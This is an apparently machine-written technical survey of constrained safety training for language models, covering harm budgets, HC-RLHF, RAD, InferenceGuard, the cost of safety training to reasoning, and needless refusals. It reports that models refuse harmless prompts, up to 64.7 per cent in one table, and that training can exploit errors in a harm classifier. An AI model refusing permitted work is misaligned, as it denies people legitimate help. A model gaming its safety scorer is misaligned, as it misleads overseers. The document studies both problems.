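Suppose nine answers each have a harm score of −5 and a tenth has +15. The average is −3, which meets even the stricter budget, although one answer in ten is very harmful. In Safety Gym, a robot can't have fewer than zero violations, which limits how much a good episode can offset a bad one. Harm scores have no such floor, so a model can offset a dangerous answer with exceptionally harmless ones. The average also depends on the mix of prompts. A model that meets the limit on the training prompts may exceed it for a user who asks mostly about weapons.

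The harm model also makes mistakes. On test data, it classified 96 per cent of answers correctly in the first round but only about 85 per cent in the two later rounds. If a harm model classifies 86 per cent of each kind of answer correctly, then out of 500 harmful and 500 safe answers it passes 70 harmful ones and 430 safe ones. If those 70 harmful answers are more detailed and so have higher reward scores, training for helpfulness makes them more likely. The cooling program BCOOLER exploited a faulty temperature sensor in a similar way.

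Dai and colleagues limited this problem by collecting new ratings in every round and having people judge the final answers. Some later studies lack such a check. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), for example, uses the same harm model for training and evaluation. If a language model has learned to exploit an error in that harm model, the evaluation will count the resulting answers as safe.

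### Attempts at stronger guarantees

Even without such errors, an average over a sample of prompts may differ from the true average. HC-RLHF, the method that Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues proposed in 2025, allows for this by setting some prompts aside for a final safety test. During training it uses a deliberately pessimistic limit:

average harm + K × standard deviation ≤ d

The finished model then answers the m prompts set aside, and with a budget of zero it passes only if

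average harm + t × standard deviation / √m ≤ 0

The factor t comes from Student's t-test and depends on the required confidence. Suppose the average is −0.2, the standard deviation is 5 and the required confidence is 90 per cent, which makes t about 1.28. With 4,000 prompts the left-hand side is −0.10, and the model passes. With 400 prompts it is +0.12, so the algorithm returns "no solution found" and the developer can keep the old model.

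In this example, the algorithm has at most a 10 per cent chance of returning a model whose true average harm exceeds the limit. This guarantee requires independent test prompts, an approximately normal sample average and users who send the same mix of prompts as in training. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues point out that attackers may rephrase their requests to avoid detection, which would violate the last condition. The guarantee also covers only harm as measured by the learned score. HC-RLHF leaves out the two terms that tie a score of zero to people's safety labels, so it is unclear how harmful an answer at the limit would be.

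In 30 trials with a small model, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model, which is just enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 10 per cent. On Llama-3.2-3B, with one trial of each algorithm at each budget, HC-RLHF met all five budgets (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answers more helpful on 55 of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 30.

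The 2026 method by Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, called RAD, addresses rare but severe harm by comparing the whole range of scores with that of the original model. It sorts each model's answers by harm and compares them rank by rank, from the most harmless to the most harmful. The constraint is

average over ranks of w × max( 0, original score − new score ) ≥ κ

The weights w can emphasise the most harmful answers, and κ is the required improvement. Suppose the original model's scores are −4, −2, 1 and 9, and the new model's are −14, −12, −1 and 12. With equal weights, the average improvement is (10 + 10 + 2 + 0)/4 = 5.5. This satisfies κ = 5 even though the worst answer has become more harmful, because setbacks count as zero in the average. The guarantee of lower risk therefore also requires that no rank gets worse. The researchers report that setbacks usually shrink towards zero by the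 end of training. In this example, the new model would also fail the constraint if all the weight were on the worst quarter of answers.

On Qwen2.5-3B, five of the seven weightings tested produced a larger share of safe answers than Safe RLHF, and the highest share was 97 per cent. Three of the seven were less helpful. GPT-4o-mini served as an independent judge on HarmBench, a set of prompts that are designed to elicit harm and were not used in training. It rated Safe RLHF slightly above the version with equal weights, but below most of the versions that emphasise the worst answers.

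### Checking each answer as the model writes it

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, place a limit on every single answer. Their method, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model unchanged and controls which continuation it uses. The state includes the remaining harm budget z, much like the drone's remaining risk allowance:

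z ← ( z − harm of the new token ) / γ

If z falls to zero or below, the task cost becomes infinite, so a policy with even a one-in-a-million chance of using up the budget has an infinite expected cost. Any policy with a finite expected cost therefore stays within the budget with probability 1, which is what "almost surely" means in the title.

The proof assumes that harm is never negative, so later tokens can't offset earlier harm, and that some policy has a finite cost. The second assumption is usually reasonable because a model can refuse to answer. But the proof covers only an exact optimum, and the practical program has to search for one. It samples several short continuations and keeps the most promising, rejecting any that a small network predicts will exhaust the harm budget.

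With Alpaca-7B, 91.04 per cent of answers stayed within the budget, compared with 100 per cent for the third-round model from Safe RLHF, which had already had safety training. Both figures rely on a learned harm model. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues leave jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) to future work. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also leaves the model unchanged but trades reward against harm instead of enforcing a budget on each answer.

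### Does safety training damage reasoning?

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how later safety training affects such a model. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B on each of two sets of 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, making five passes through the set. The responses in DirectRefusal contained a short fixed thought and a refusal, while those in SafeChain contained long chains of thought. The table gives average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

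| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and left nearly a third of the answers harmful. Two other models also lost accuracy, though one that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 lost only 1 point on the science test with SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because SafeChain's text came from a closely related model.

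*ThinkSafe* (2026) is consistent with that explanation. It has the model write its own safety examples and reports a favourable balance between safety and reasoning. The training method may also matter. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that supervised safety training weakened reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning improved both reasoning and safety.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, combine reinforcement learning with a direct protection for reasoning. They train on safety and reasoning tasks together and compute an update for each, g_s and g_r. If the safety update works against the reasoning update, the program replaces it with the closest one that doesn't:

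new g_s = g_s − ( min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖² ) g_r

This is the projection from the solar-power case, applied to changes in the network's weights instead of to actions. If g_r is (0, 1) and g_s is (3, −1), the new safety update is (3, 0). The protection is exact only for very small steps.

On a 7-billion-parameter model, the average safety score rose from 44 to 93 per cent, while the average on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests fell from 65.5 to 64.8. Models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters improved slightly on those tests. Some individual scores fell more than the averages show. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on one coding test, for example, fell from 39.8 to 33.7. Removing the projection lowered the mathematics score by 2.5 points and the coding score by 1.2. Both drops are small compared with the 31-point drop under DirectRefusal, so most of the improvement over DirectRefusal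 probably comes from other parts of the training.

The large loss in *Safety Tax* therefore seems to come from fine-tuning only on refusals rather than from safety itself. A smaller loss may be harder to remove. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that earlier remedies reduced the damage but left a slight drawback.

### Needless refusals

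A model can keep its reasoning ability and still become less useful if it refuses harmless requests. For instance, it may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because the question contains the word "kill". Some refusals are unavoidable, because any safe policy has to turn down a request for help with a murder. A better method can avoid the needless ones, which are more like the braking rule that required ten times the stopping distance.

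Sun and colleagues measured such refusals on three sets of harmless prompts. Many of these prompts resemble harmful ones, so the refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users would see. The safety score is the average on two sets of harmful prompts.

| Model or training method | Harmless prompts refused | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (7 billion parameters) | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3% |
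| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7% | 97.1% |
| SAVeR² | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR² with harmless examples | 22.3% | 96.1% |

The version of SAVeR² that preserved reasoning so well refused almost half of the harmless prompts. Mathematics and coding tests don't show these refusals, because their questions rarely look dangerous. Adding harmless examples to training, with a reward for recognising and answering them, more than halved the needless refusals but lowered the safety score by 3 points.

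Newer models do much better on the older tests for needless refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models prompts from ten public test sets and found the classic tests close to saturated, so they now do little to tell models apart. Specialist work remains harder to judge. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about biological research and argues that the refusal rate alone ranks them wrongly. A model that answers everything would score perfectly on avoiding needless refusals, so the benchmark includes a separate set of 15 prompts that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the time.
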